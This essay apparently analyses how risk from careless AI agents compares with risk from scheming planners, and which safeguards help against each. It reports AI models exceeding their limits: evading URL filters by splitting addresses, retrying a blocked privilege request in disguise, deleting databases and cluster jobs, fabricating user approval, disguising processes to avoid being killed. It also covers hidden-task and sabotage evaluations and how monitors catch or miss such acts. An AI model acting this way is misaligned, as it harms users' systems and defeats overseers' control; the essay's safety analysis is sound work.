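Anthropic made a similar point about access when it considered whether one copy of Opus 4.6 might come across something that turns it against its users. It thought this copy was very unlikely to have enough access to cause a catastrophe within a single context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. To do more, the copy would have to spread its aims to other copies through channels that staff can read. Anthropic was discussing misalignment, but the point about access applies equally to mistakes, because a session without enough access to cause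 a catastrophe can't cause one by accident either.

The record so far supports the defence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got round limits on the data it could reach, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Submitting a form is about as simple as a harmful act can be. Some of the cases involved websites of federal, state or local government agencies in the United States, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

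This is a good defence of a claim about catastrophes, but it won't help a hospital or a bank decide whether to give an agent access to its systems. Losing all its records would be a disaster for the hospital but far too small to count as a catastrophe. People who read "very low risk" in a company's report can easily miss that difference.

The defence also relies on resistance, which some systems don't provide. Software that installs itself on many machines at once is a well-documented example. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The crash was an accident, and no AI agent was responsible. The update did its damage before anyone could object, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The incident is evidence that one unplanned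 act can do enormous damage, but the world recovered, and the harm was still a long way from a global catastrophe.

For an AI company, the more worrying setting for an accident may be its own safety systems. According to the February report, none of Anthropic's pathways directly causes mass casualties, but each creates the conditions for a later disaster. Accidents should be held to the same standard, so an accident only has to damage something that would have prevented a catastrophe and go unnoticed for long enough.

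rud.is describes a lapse of this kind from the August report. Anthropic pays outside firms to have people rate its models' answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, all of this traffic ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests about biology. About 50,000 people, whom only the outside firms had vetted, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have caught, so the lapse removed the evidence that might have revealed it.

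Nothing suggests that an AI chose that setting, and apparently no harm followed. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse in the 62 flagged, apart from those produced by its own testers. It also argued that real help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated exchanges. But this small, easy act disabled a safeguard against catastrophe for eleven months, and nobody resisted it because nobody knew about it.

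An AI agent could make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic was already using Opus 4.6 in February for work on security and deployment safeguards, among other things. If such an agent switched off a monitor by mistake, the act would be rare and simple, but it might affect future risk much as a deliberate sabotage pathway would. This is the strongest reason to add single unplanned actions to the list, even for an assessor who cares only about catastrophes.

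For other settings, the case is mostly conjecture. A mistaken command in a power grid's control system, a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens or a military network could in principle do far more harm than any accident an AI agent is publicly known to have caused. How likely such an accident is depends on details such as whether a second person has to confirm the command, whether the equipment physically limits what it will do, and whether the same command can reach the backups. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, "permissions decide what damage is possible". An assessor can inspect those permissions without first determining the agent's goals.

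## Evidence that reassures about a planner and counts against a careless agent

Permissions limit a planner and an erratic agent equally, but a single finding about how well a model works can make a planner look less dangerous and a careless agent more dangerous.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that it occasionally got dates wrong, ignored available tools, and deleted files by accident. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, the February 2026 assessment that lists the eight pathways, counted these errors in the model's favour. Many of them happened in coding, which Anthropic had trained the model heavily to do well. A model that makes mistakes there would probably also make mistakes while hiding a hostile goal through many monitored tests, which nobody had trained it to do. Anthropic called this "indirect but non-negligible" evidence that the model couldn't have kept such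 a goal hidden.

That is a reasonable inference about a planner, but with an erratic agent, deleting files by accident is the hazard. Two months after the report, an agent running Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database.

### Unreliability as a safety argument

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability *r*, independently of the other steps. If any slip exposes a planner, a scheme of *n* steps succeeds with probability *r*^*n*. A careless agent doing a job of the same length slips at least once with probability 1 − *r*^*n*. These probabilities add up to one, so anything that lowers the planner's chance of success raises the careless agent's chance of a slip by the same amount.

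Most slips do no damage. The table assumes that one in a hundred causes damage, and that the scheme and the ordinary job both take fifty steps.

| Reliability per step | Chance that a planner completes its scheme without a slip | Chance that a careless agent does damage in one job |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05% |

An assessor who takes comfort from the 8% is looking at the row in which the careless agent does the most damage.

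People may also give a better agent more work or harder work. A company might give the agent in the first row a hundred such jobs a year and the agent in the last row ten thousand. Each job would be about fifty times safer, but the expected number of damaging incidents would rise from about 2.5 a year to 5. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released, and also probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in greater danger because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs.

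The February report used several other measurements to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide a hostile goal (its third claim) or carry out an ambitious plan under monitoring (its fourth). Most of these measurements can also be read as reasons to worry about a careless agent.

| Finding | If the model were a planner | If the model is erratic |
|---|---|---|
| It made date errors, ignored tools and deleted files by accident | It would probably have given itself away in testing | It will make similar errors on live systems |
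| It completed a secret side task 18% of the time while monitored | It would fail or attract attention on most attempts | No bearing, because it has nothing to hide |
| None of 16 staff thought that better tools could make it a substitute for a junior researcher within three months | It couldn't manage a long campaign | It will go wrong on long tasks that nobody supervises |
| It struggled to revise its work when new information came in | Its plans would break when circumstances changed | It may carry on after signs that it has the wrong database |
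| Research models that Anthropic had deliberately made misaligned misbehaved inconsistently | Small changes in training don't easily produce a planner | Training can produce a model that misbehaves unpredictably |

The 18% comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which researchers tell a model to complete a hidden task while appearing to work only on another. The rate was 16% when the model couldn't write out its reasoning first. At 18%, a saboteur would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding five times in a row, if its attempts were independent. Anthropic concluded that a model with this level of skill and a hidden goal of its own would almost certainly be caught. It also conceded that the test wasn't strong evidence, partly because nobody had measured how well people do at it.

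The staff survey was less reassuring than its headline result. Staff doubted that the model could manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities or weigh the company's priorities against one another, but their median estimate was that it had doubled their productivity. People can therefore find a model useful enough to give it a great deal of work even if it is too unreliable to carry out a conspiracy.

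Anthropic's example of a low-risk situation is one where models can't reliably carry out complex technical work and people are heavily involved in reviewing and revising what they produce. Without that human involvement, the models' unreliability makes accidents more likely. By February, Anthropic was using Opus 4.6 in some settings that had no human operator.

An AI's unreliability also protects against a planner, because it gives people a reason to check the AI's work. Those checks would make sabotage harder too. Anthropic reported in April that its staff didn't blindly trust Mythos Preview. They knew that it wrote vulnerable code, overstated research results, and made simple errors that caused safety measures to look less promising than they were. If such errors became rare, staff would have less reason to check its work.

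By April the argument from unreliability had weakened. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task the pathways required if it had enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failures. It therefore stopped arguing from general limits to the model's abilities and kept only its arguments about secrecy and reliability. In SHADE-Arena, the model's success rate at hidden tasks while writing out long reasoning had risen from about zero to about 3.8%.

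### Harms too rare for tests to find

A planner could compensate for its own unreliability by acting so rarely that tests would probably miss it. The April update describes a test in which models had to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do this when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a random identifier. Mythos Preview acted less often than specified. In more realistic settings, with no obvious source of randomness or suggested method, every model stopped acting altogether. The models tended to second-guess themselves whenever their own procedure called for the action.

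Anthropic concluded that its models probably couldn't follow a rare-attack strategy in realistic conditions. This is reassuring about planners, but it doesn't tell us whether an erratic agent will cause rare harm, since that takes no strategy. A short trial will almost certainly miss a mistake that rare, as the worked example of the destroyed databases showed.

Anthropic also calculated that even a planner with perfect control of its rate couldn't count on attacking exactly once. If it attacks at each of *n* opportunities with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of exactly one attack is

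*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

If a planner attacks independently with probability *p* at each of *n* opportunities, its chance of attacking exactly once is largest when *p* = 1/*n*. When there are many opportunities, that maximum is about 37%. The planner then has another 37% chance of never attacking and a 26% chance of attacking at least twice.

Anthropic took this as support for its view that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, giving the monitors another chance. The figures don't quite support this, because a planner that attacks at all still attacks only once in 58% of cases. Anthropic's better argument is that a model is unlikely to choose its rate so precisely, and a higher rate would produce more repeats.

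The same arithmetic applies to an accident that happens once a year on average. In more than half of the years with any such accident, there is only one, so staff have no second one to learn from.

### Measuring recklessness

Anthropic treated the recklessness of Opus 4.6 as reassuring too. The February report attributed the model's overeager behaviour to "the simple goal of completing assigned tasks", which left no need to suppose a hidden goal. Each reckless act that the user's task can explain is therefore slight evidence against a planner, but it is also evidence that the model is careless.

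The April update described the same pattern in more serious forms. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took excessive measures to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* mentions a model that was asked to end one job and shut down others too. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a model that tried to start a process with more permissions than its own. An automatic check blocked the attempt. The model acknowledged that the check was right, then disguised the request and tried again, and the check blocked that attempt too.

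The card describes the rate of such actions in early versions as "very low". Before the final version, Anthropic added training exercises that penalised four behaviours: gaining unauthorised permissions, destructive clean-ups, destructive workarounds, and going well beyond the task. The exercises rewarded the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for finishing the job, so it had no incentive to do the same thing more discreetly. Some exercises began after the misdeed, to teach the model to admit it and avoid making things worse. Anthropic says all the severe incidents came from versions that predated some of its most effective training changes. The Institute for Security and Technology notes, however, that Anthropic didn't think it had eliminated reckless and deceptive behaviour.

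Anthropic tested two versions of the monitor that reads its agents' transcripts. The version in use in April caught all the synthetic examples of dangerous or scheming behaviour, while the earlier one caught 92%. On seven real transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour, the April version caught five and the earlier one caught six. A difference of one transcript could easily be chance, but the improvement at catching schemers gives no reason to expect an improvement at catching reckless agents.

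In two other incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but a second filter, which decides what researchers see, didn't pass them on. Anthropic thought this was probably because the filter focused on its high-risk pathways.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a more systematic measurement. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. The researchers started with records of real coding sessions inside Anthropic in which a Claude model had done something destructive without proper authorisation or against an explicit instruction. Examples included deleting files, altering live databases and bypassing the automatic checks on code changes.

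The researchers cut off each session record just before the destructive act and let other models continue for up to eight actions. Another Claude model simulated the computer's responses, using the original files where it could, and a judge scored each continuation from 0 to 10 for destructiveness and related qualities. Claude models are more likely to repeat a destructive act when continuing their own sessions, so the researchers used sessions from several models and averaged the results.

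Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, and more likely than Claude Opus 4.8. Its destructive acts also tended to have larger effects. It might change a shared database instead of the code on one machine. It bypassed safeguards and went beyond the request more often than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic added that destructive acts were rare in absolute terms, with 1–2% of sessions flagged.

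The test starts from situations in which some Claude model has already gone wrong, so it compares models well but gives a poor estimate of how often a model goes wrong in ordinary work. It would also miss any situation in which only the newest model makes a mistake.

Other figures in the card look much smaller. Monitoring of real internal use found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). But an agent may produce many completions in a session. With a hundred completions per session, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean an attempt in about one session in a hundred. Low rates per action are strongly reassuring about a planner, which needs many successes in a row, but the risk from a careless agent depends as much on the number of actions as on the rate.

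Another test gave the model an impossible task, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist. The right response was to tell the user, but an overeager model would write the missing email and send it. Mythos 5 did slightly worse on this kind of test than Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview, whatever its instructions, though instructions that discouraged overeager behaviour reduced it.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage safety research. The model never started sabotage unprompted. But when the researchers gave it the record of a project in which an AI had already begun compromising the work, it actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. The lack of unprompted sabotage is evidence against a stable hostile goal. The continuations suggest that the model sometimes carries on with whatever it finds itself doing,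 which is dangerous even without a plan.

### What the model registers when it breaks a rule

In one exercise described in the June card, Mythos 5 needed figures from a public web page, but its instructions forbade direct internet access. A filter rejected its first attempt. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would just check whether the network was reachable. Its next command split the web address into pieces so that the filter wouldn't recognise it.

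Anthropic examined the model's internal activity with a tool that translates it into short descriptions in ordinary language. When the model wrote the fragments, the descriptions included a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". The model therefore seemed to represent the command internally as an evasion while describing it in its text as a routine check. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent things, and that its output shows which ideas the model associates with a situation, not what it is deliberately reasoning about. Researchers had found similar signs in early versions of Mythos Preview, in which internal features linked to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion became active during reckless acts.

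This is why reckless actions fall between those of a planner and those of an erratic agent. The model registers that it is doing something forbidden, and may describe it misleadingly, while still working on the user's task.

The finding adds to the worry about planners because it shows that a model can represent an act as forbidden and leave that out of its written reasoning, which staff rely on to detect schemes. It is partly reassuring about carelessness, since a model that can tell when it is breaking a rule can respond to a clearer one. For example, Opus 4.7 stopped attacking a real company's site when the operator added an explicit note.

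A clear rule is less effective when a model wrongly thinks it has permission. Early users of Mythos 5 reported rare cases in which it imagined that they had requested or approved a risky action. In one case that monitoring found, it made up a message from the user confirming a change to an experiment and then went ahead with the change. A rule requiring approval wouldn't have stopped it if it believed the message was real.

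Behaviour that looks like a planner's can also come from a faulty set-up. In one exercise, several Mythos 5 agents were working on mathematics problems. Anthropic had accidentally started them in the same directory, where they had to share files and a limited allowance of computing requests. The agents began killing one another's processes. Some gave their own processes misleading names to avoid being killed, and some launched decoys. Assessors look for deception and self-preservation in a planner, but here both arose among agents competing for shared resources.

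Mythos 5 also once gave itself permission to edit files it needed by adding a script to a start-up file that would later run with higher privileges. The script then deleted itself. The model had labelled the script clearly and told the user about it in its final message. This openness is reassuring about the model's goals, since a self-deleting script otherwise looks like an attempt to destroy evidence. But inserting untested code where it will run with high privileges is just as dangerous when the model is open about it.

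### Which kind of failure grows with capability

If models become more reliable as they improve, careless harm per task should fall and planners should become more dangerous. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) is the best-known argument that this account is incomplete. It relies on error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs rather than from a constant bias.

Hägele and colleagues asked each question at least 30 times in most experiments. The coding tasks were real software bugs, and the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. The safety questions covered risky behaviour, such as a wish to survive. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, whose members differ mainly in size.

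Their most robust result is that variance's share grows as models reason for longer or take more actions. This could partly reflect difficulty, because hard questions take longer and produce more mistakes of every kind. To control for difficulty, the researchers split attempts at the same question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts had a much higher share of variance, though both groups were about equally accurate. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

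Results for model size were mixed within the Qwen3 family, as described earlier. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the models got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey, one group ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

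Hägele and colleagues illustrate their forecast of industrial accidents with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They still worry about bias from training on a badly chosen goal, and they think developers should give this relatively more attention.

Averaging the answers of several runs reduces variance, and in one experiment the variance was inversely proportional to the number of runs averaged. But averaging doesn't work for irreversible actions, because once one run has deleted a database, the other runs can't undo it.

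Variance can account for a growing share of a model's errors even as errors from both bias and variance become less common. Suppose two models each attempt the same coding task many times, and each failure is scored as 1.

| | Failure rate | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Newer model | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The newer model is better in every respect, including variance, but its errors are more "incoherent". It fails 100 times in a thousand tasks, where the older model failed 400 times. If people respond by giving it ten times as many tasks, it fails 1,000 times. Variance accounts for 90% of its error in either case, so an assessor can't use that share to tell whether the damage has gone down or up.

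### Objections to the measure

The share of error that comes from variance doesn't measure how large the risk is from either accidents or planners, and this is critics' main complaint. Almost any rare failure scores as incoherent, whether it was a blunder or an attack.

Hägele and colleagues don't claim that the measure shows how often models fail. They say they care mainly about what the errors look like, and that using shares separates this from the error rate. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", which critics had found misleading because it ordinarily suggests a muddled mind. This is a fair defence of the paper's measurements, but to forecast that industrial accidents will matter more than schemes, someone has to estimate how often each will happen and how much harm each will do.

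Critics also object that the measure leaves out deceptive models. In the framework of Hägele and colleagues, scheming counts as bias, because a scheming model would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. But the measure detects this only if the unwanted outcome appears during the test. If a model answers science questions honestly while it waits for a better opportunity, the test can't detect its bias. The researchers acknowledge that their method requires a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives.

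The paper's defenders reasonably argue that variance is still some evidence against planners. A very capable model with the wrong goal should usually know which action serves that goal best and take it every time, so its failures should look alike. Scattered failures therefore make a single stable goal a less likely explanation. But a planner may choose at random on purpose to be unpredictable, just as the defender in the patrol game did better by tossing a coin.

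Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect variance. A language model works step by step, so small deviations add up unless something corrects them, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all such systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. Critics reply that only a vanishingly small fraction produce grammatical English either, yet training has achieved that, and AI companies are working hard to make models pursue long tasks reliably. Hägele and colleagues answer that this training reduces total error without specifically targeting the balance between bias and variance. That may be right, but a company that succeeds will have an agent that can pursue a goal for longer, whether the goal is good or bad.

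Anthropic repeated about 2,900 simulated scenarios and scored how similarly each model behaved across the repeats. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were far more consistent than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Mythos 5 was slightly less consistent than Mythos Preview. These scores cover all behaviour, not just errors, so they don't refute the earlier finding about the composition of errors. They do suggest that overall inconsistency isn't simply growing.

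Recklessness hasn't closely followed capability either. Mythos 5 was more capable and more destructive than Opus 4.8, but the two newer models that Anthropic tested in its simulated hacking exercises behaved much less harmfully than Mythos 5. Differences in training are at least as likely to explain this as differences in ability.

The biggest problem for an assessor may be that bias doesn't correspond to the planner, or variance to the erratic agent. A misleading folder name that fools every copy of a model produces pure bias without any hostile goal. Variance also combines several kinds of carelessness. An agent might forget an instruction from early in a long task, fail to check something easy to look up, or break a rule it knows.

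Researchers could separate careless failures from deliberate ones by rerunning them with changes. They could first repeat the relevant instruction just before the agent acts. If that prevents the harm, the agent had probably lost track of the instruction or given it too little weight. They could then give the agent an easy way to ask a question or stop. The failures that remain after both changes are the most likely to involve an agent that knows what it is doing, and researchers would have to investigate those for signs of a goal.

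## How safeguards divide between deliberate and accidental harm

An assessor who has measured both risks still has to decide how to divide a limited budget between them. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to allocate scarce resources, studied a version of this problem after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when the United States government needed protection against both terrorists and storms. A terrorist, unlike a storm, chooses where to strike, so a good defence against one can be a poor defence against the other.

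### Storms and attackers

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared deliberate and accidental harm in one model. A defender divides a fixed amount of a resource, such as guards or money, among several sites. The model assumes that defence has a linear effect, so each extra unit at a site reduces the damage there by the same amount.

A defender preparing for a storm should concentrate resources where one more unit saves the most on average, because each site's chance of being hit is fixed. An attacker will go for the most vulnerable site, so the defender should instead spread resources. Strengthening that site makes another one the most vulnerable, and it then needs strengthening too. In general, neither plan matches the common practice of allocating resources proportionally.

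Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give a formula for the attacker case. Suppose that an attack on site *i* costs *bᵢ* if nobody defends it, and that each unit of defence reduces the cost by *aᵢ*. The defender should pick a single level of loss, θ, and bring every site that would lose more than θ down to that level. Each of those sites gets

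*xᵢ* = (*bᵢ* − θ) / *aᵢ*

units, and the other sites get none. The right θ is the lowest level the budget can pay for.

The attacker in this model maximises harm, so θ is a conservative bound on the average harm from any single event, including an accident.

### Two targets and ten units

Suppose a company's agents can reach a customer database, which would cost 100 to lose, and a shared file store, which would cost 25. The company has ten units of defence, each of which cuts the chance of damage at one target by 10 percentage points.

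The formula gives eight units to the database and two to the file store. An attack then succeeds 20% of the time on the database and 80% of the time on the file store, but the average loss is 20 in both cases, so the attacker can't do better by switching targets. The company can't do better by moving a unit, because the average loss from an attack on the database would rise to 30 with seven and three, and the average loss from an attack on the file store would rise to 22.5 with nine and one.

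Now suppose the agents do most of their work in the file store, so 90% of accidents happen there. Under the same split, the average loss per accident is also 20, consistent with the bound. But each unit at the file store reduces that average by 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, while each unit at the database reduces it by only 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the company puts all ten units on the file store, accidents there do no damage, and the average loss falls to 0.1 × 100 = 10.

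The table assumes one attack and 30 accidents a year.

| Units on database and file store | Loss from the attack | Loss from 30 accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 20 | 600 | 620 |
| 0 and 10 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The guarantee of the plan designed for the attacker holds for every event, but the plan still leads to higher total losses over the year. Each unit that the company moves from the file store to the database reduces losses by 10 per attack and increases them by 1.25 per accident. The 8 and 2 split is therefore better only if there are fewer than eight accidents for every attack.

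A company that plans only for the yearly attack can set too small a budget as well as divide it badly. An eleventh unit would cut the loss per incident at both targets from 20 to 18. That saves 2 on the attack alone, but 62 when the 30 accidents are included. A manager who counted only the attack would therefore refuse the unit at a price of 10, even though it would be worth buying.

There are two good arguments for the plan designed for an attacker. The first is that concentrating safeguards requires the company to know where its accidents happen. If it has the figures backwards and 90% of accidents hit the database, putting all ten units on the file store loses 90 per accident, while the 8 and 2 split still loses 20. In this example, giving the file store all ten units is best only if fewer than one accident in five hits the database.

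The other reply is that an attack might do far more damage than any accident. Suppose that all 30 accidents hit the file store and none hit the first target, and that the chance of an attack is one in a hundred each year. A unit on the file store saves 30 × 2.5 = 75 a year. A unit on the first target is worth more than that only if losing the target would cost over 75,000, or 3,000 times as much as losing the file store. A company worried about a global catastrophe may well believe the loss would be that large, but it has to make the comparison to know.

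### When the attacker responds

In the linear model, the attacker chooses where to strike but always strikes equally hard. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) also lets the attacker choose how much effort to make. The defender can spend on protection against terrorism, natural disasters, or both. Spending has diminishing returns, and each side knows what the other values. If the defender spends on both, the last pound spent on each should bring the same benefit.

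Their main result is that more defence can lead an attacker to try harder. In one example, an attacker who badly wants to damage a target puts in about 6 units of effort when it is undefended and has an 8.6% chance of success. If the defender invests 11.5 units, the attacker roughly doubles the effort to 12.5, and the chance of success falls to 5%. A defender who expected the effort to stay the same would have predicted 3.3%. The attacker gives up only when the investment reaches 49 units.

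An erratic agent doesn't adapt to get around better error-checking, but a planner may look for ways around the safeguards meant to stop it. Money spent on preventing accidents should therefore deliver roughly what engineers expect, while money spent on stopping a planner may deliver less.

As the number of targets grows, fortifying them one by one becomes a less effective way to stop terrorists, who can always move to a weaker one. Zhuang and Bier give an example in which a defender should protect a lone target only against terrorism. When they add a second target that the attacker values thirty times as much, the defender should protect the first only against natural disasters and the second only against terrorism. Zhuang and Bier concluded that the US Department of Homeland Security's strong emphasis on terrorism over natural disasters may have been misplaced. They intended their results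 as qualitative guidance and exempted measures such as intelligence, which protect every target at once.

*Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) suggests that defence may help much less against random attacks than against deliberate ones. In a calculation for ten cities with very unequal expected losses, defence cut the damage from a deliberate attack by 53% on average, but the damage from random attacks by less than 9%. A deliberate attacker targets the few most valuable cities, so defending them helps a great deal, while random attacks mostly hit undefended cities.

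The two results differ because the cities are so unequal and because the attackers in the two models have different options. In both models, guarding a few chosen places does little against accidents that could happen anywhere. An AI agent with a command line may be able to reach thousands of files and servers, so unless the company knows where its agents go wrong, it will usually do better with safeguards that apply wherever the agent is working.

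### Safeguards that work against both

*Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) divides protection into three types: against disasters only, terrorism only, or all hazards. Safeguards for AI agents can be divided in much the same way.

Narrow permissions are the clearest safeguard against both deliberate and accidental harm, because an agent with no means of deleting a database can't do it on purpose or by mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task needs. It warns that lapses "can change the impact of a buggy agent from minor to catastrophic". The credential the PocketOS agent found had far wider powers than the staff realised.

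Isolation means running an agent where it can't reach anything outside its task. The same guidance recommends it in case an agent behaves "unexpectedly or maliciously", which covers both kinds of agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes limits on posting to the internet or editing files as a way to prevent unexpected harm. Isolation only helps if the environment is actually closed, and Anthropic's models reached strangers' systems from test environments that staff believed were closed.

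Backups work regardless of why the data disappeared, provided that the agent can't delete them and that they can restore the system. PocketOS's backups failed the first condition. Organisations can check the second by rehearsing a recovery. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to test their procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, and the same rehearsal would prepare them for an accident.

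A human can also approve irreversible acts before they happen. The guidance calls for this before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. Designers and operators decide which acts need approval, never the agent. Keeping that decision from the agent suits both threats, since an agent planning harm wouldn't ask for approval and an erratic agent doesn't know it is about to make a mistake.

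*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to stop irreversible acts beforehand instead of relying on detection. A defender divides a budget *B* between detection, *S*, and prevention, *B* − *S*. The total risk is

*b₀*e^(−*S*) + λ(1 + δ*S*)e^(−2(*B* − *S*))

The first term is ordinary, reversible harm, which detection reduces. The second is irreversible harm, which prevention reduces and which grows with the attacker's capability, λ. Detection also increases the second term, with strength δ, because attackers who expect staff to catch and reverse their work turn to irreversible acts. Once λ exceeds *b₀*e^(2*B*)/(2 + δ), the defender should spend the whole budget on prevention.

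An erratic agent doesn't change its behaviour because someone is watching, so its δ is zero and its threshold is higher than the attacker's. For example, with *B* = 2, *b₀* = 1 and δ = 1 for the attacker, the threshold is about 18 for the attacker and 27 for the erratic agent. A defender who plans only for the attacker may therefore cut detection too early. Beyond their thresholds, the advice for both agents is the same.

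Where a company enforces these limits matters as much as which ones it chooses. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, reports two failures. In one, an agent blocked from broadcasting messages spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. In the other, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of room for their instructions, lost them and deleted the user's home directory. The first failure looks reckless and the second erratic, but the study recommends handling such risks the same way, by enforcing limits in the software that carries out the agent's commands instead of in its written instructions.

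*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends removing unsafe tools from the agent's list altogether. An agent that doesn't have a tool can't argue for an exception or look for a way past a check.

People who start from opposite threats choose similar safeguards, which is some evidence of overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on agents. The report's safeguards are for agents that are "compromised, misused, or malfunctioning", and it explicitly leaves out agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. It still recommends minimal permissions, human approval and shutdown mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with.

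Builders in the practitioners' study admitted that some teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might slow their agents down. One said, "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the research, notes that stricter rules also block some harmless actions, and it suggests rules that tighten when there is uncertainty or a suspected attack. This approach works better against attacks than accidents. A careless deletion may come without warning signs, so the rules would still be loose when the agent made its mistake.

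### Safeguards aimed at one kind of harm

Some safeguards mainly guard against concealment, and they add little protection against an agent that hides nothing. One example is keeping logs where agents can't alter them, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises.

Other safeguards mainly address error. Clearly marking live systems helps only if the agent would rather not damage them, though it did change Claude Mythos 5's behavior in Anthropic's reruns. An agent planning harm could use the same label to choose its target.

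The ability to undo an agent's actions is more widely useful. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of whatever an agent is about to delete or overwrite, so that staff can restore it. Databases have long kept transaction logs for the same purpose. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes hidden snapshots that make every change to the agent's files reversible. The Singapore Consensus also mentions Google Cloud's proposal to group an agent's actions into bundles that staff can reverse together.

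Undo also works against a planner's sabotage if someone notices it in time and the saved copies are stored where the agent can't delete them. It can't reverse the theft of data or the leak of a secret. *Parallax* acknowledges that undo also can't recall a sent email or reverse a change on another company's system, and recommends human approval for such irreversible acts.

Confirmation steps make the agent ask the user before it goes ahead. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's Operator agent asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

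A request for approval should contain facts that the agent didn't supply. The agent that misunderstood the folder named "active" would have asked permission to delete unfinished backups, and a busy person might well have agreed. If the storage system had added that the folder held the only usable restore points, the request would have been much harder to approve without thinking. A planner would also find this safeguard harder to get round, because it couldn't choose the storage system's wording.

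### Locked doors

A safeguard against dishonesty can make an accident worse. Managers at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York kept a stairway door locked to prevent theft, so that workers had to leave by a route where someone could check their bags. On 25 March 1911, a fire started on the eighth floor, probably from a match or cigarette in a bin of fabric scraps. One survivor said the first warning reached the ninth floor at the same time as the fire.

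Flames blocked one stairway within three minutes. The locked door closed off the other, and the foreman who had the key had already escaped by another route. The fire killed 146 people, partly because of the lock, but also because the building had no sprinklers, the fire escape collapsed and the fire department's ladders were too short. Historians have also suggested that the managers locked the door to keep union organisers out.

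The lock was effective against thieves because it removed a way out, which also made it deadly in a fire. Securing the factory against dishonest workers therefore made it less safe against careless ones. One careless worker was probably enough to start the fire, and the lock helped make it a disaster.

The closest documented parallel among AI safeguards, though a loose one, is approval fatigue, in which people get used to saying yes to an agent that keeps asking for permission. The Singapore Consensus reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, describe this as a core weakness of approving actions one at a time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* warns that users who have to approve the same operations in every session end up approving everything automatically, which defeats the safeguard.

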